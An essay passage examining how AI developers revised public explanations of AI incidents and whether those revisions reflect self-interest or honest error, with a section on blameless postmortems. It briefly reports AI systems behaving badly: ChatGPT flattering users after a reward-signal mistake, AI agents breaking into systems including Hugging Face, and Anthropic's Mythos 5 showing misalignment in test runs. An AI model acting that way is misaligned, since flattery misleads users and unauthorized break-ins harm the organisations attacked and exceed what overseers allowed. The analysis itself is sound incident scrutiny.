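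The revisions are more informative, but there are few of them. In three of the four clear cases (the flattery and the two sets of break-ins), the new explanation was worse for the developer. xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts moved the other way, from training to users and then to leftover instructions. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, at least three of four would be worse for the developer about 31% of the time.

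"Least costly" is also vague. Blaming an employee for an unauthorized edit protects the model's reputation but reveals that one person could change what millions of users saw. Someone determined to defend the prediction could apply the label to almost any explanation after the fact.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their own training

The goblins did little damage to OpenAI, since they were funny and mostly harmless and gave the company a chance to show off its auditing. The flattery was more serious, but many people already suspected that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT flatter them to keep them talking, and blaming an honest mistake with a reward signal was less damaging to the company than that suspicion.

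Admitting a fault can also benefit a company. In *Mea Culpa*, Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) analyzed 21 years of annual reports from 14 companies and found that companies that blamed bad results on causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. One likely reason is that a company that controls the cause can also fix it. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may find it easier to admit mistakes.

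When OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face break-in, it also knew that METR and Redwood Research would publish a report the same day, so leaving out an embarrassing fact would have been risky. OpenAI was still selective about what it disclosed. Forlini observed that its 37-page report was less technical than Hugging Face's shorter account and omitted the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference.

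Anthropic's reversal is the hardest to explain by self-interest. Its first post ended with a list of flattering differences from OpenAI's case, and the September assessment partly undercut that list. Anthropic also volunteered that one of its training decisions had probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment. It did have self-interested reasons to be frank, since METR's outside review was coming and a company that sells itself on safety has a reputation for frankness to protect. But METR might never have discovered the training decision, and Anthropic could have kept its first explanation.

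### Honest reasons for getting it wrong

Early explanations can be wrong even when no one distorts the truth. Anthropic published its July account a week after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. That left very little time for experiments, and the search had missed one incident.

Engineers also tend to check the most recent change first, for good reason. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that about 70% of outages result from changes to a live system. But checking recent changes is more likely to reveal what triggered a failure than what made it possible.

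Configuration causes are also quicker to confirm. An engineer can remove a line from a prompt and rerun a hundred conversations in an afternoon, whereas comparing two training runs may take weeks. An honest company would therefore often blame configuration first and training later, as a self-interested one would. So the fact that three revisions moved toward explanations that were worse for the developer is almost no evidence of motive.

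A more useful question is what the company already knew. In July, Anthropic published Mythos 5's "NOT okay" remark even though it weakened the company's argument. Anyone hiding a problem with the model would probably have left the remark out, so haste or wishful thinking is a better explanation than concealment. OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face left out alerts that its staff had already handled. That looks worse, although the people who wrote it may not yet have connected those alerts with the attack.

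### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies investigate failures with a blameless postmortem, a written account that explains what happened and why without blaming individuals. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, helped popularize the practice in a 2012 essay, and Google's handbook recommends it. The method resembles safety reporting in aviation and medicine. Investigators assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly given what they knew. An engineer who expects punishment will leave out the detail that explains the accident, so removing the threat should produce a more accurate account.

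xAI did the opposite in February 2025, when it blamed a single employee. A blameless account would have had to concentrate on the missing review.

The practice has drawbacks when a company uses it in public. It protects the executive who approved a hurried launch as well as the engineer who made a typo, though the executive's decision may be the more important cause. It also favors causes with an obvious fix, such as a missing check, over causes without one, such as the company's desire to launch before its rival.

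Anthropic invoked this tradition in its July post, writing that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular, the firm that had built the test environments. But readers could mistake this statement about who will make the fixes for a finding about the cause.

In a blameless postmortem, investigators assume that an engineer acted reasonably on false information, which encourages the engineer to be frank in later interviews. That assumption also works badly for a model. Anthropic made much the same assumption about Claude Mythos 5 in its first account, where it had no such benefit, and relied on it in place of tests that it could have run before publishing but ran only afterward.
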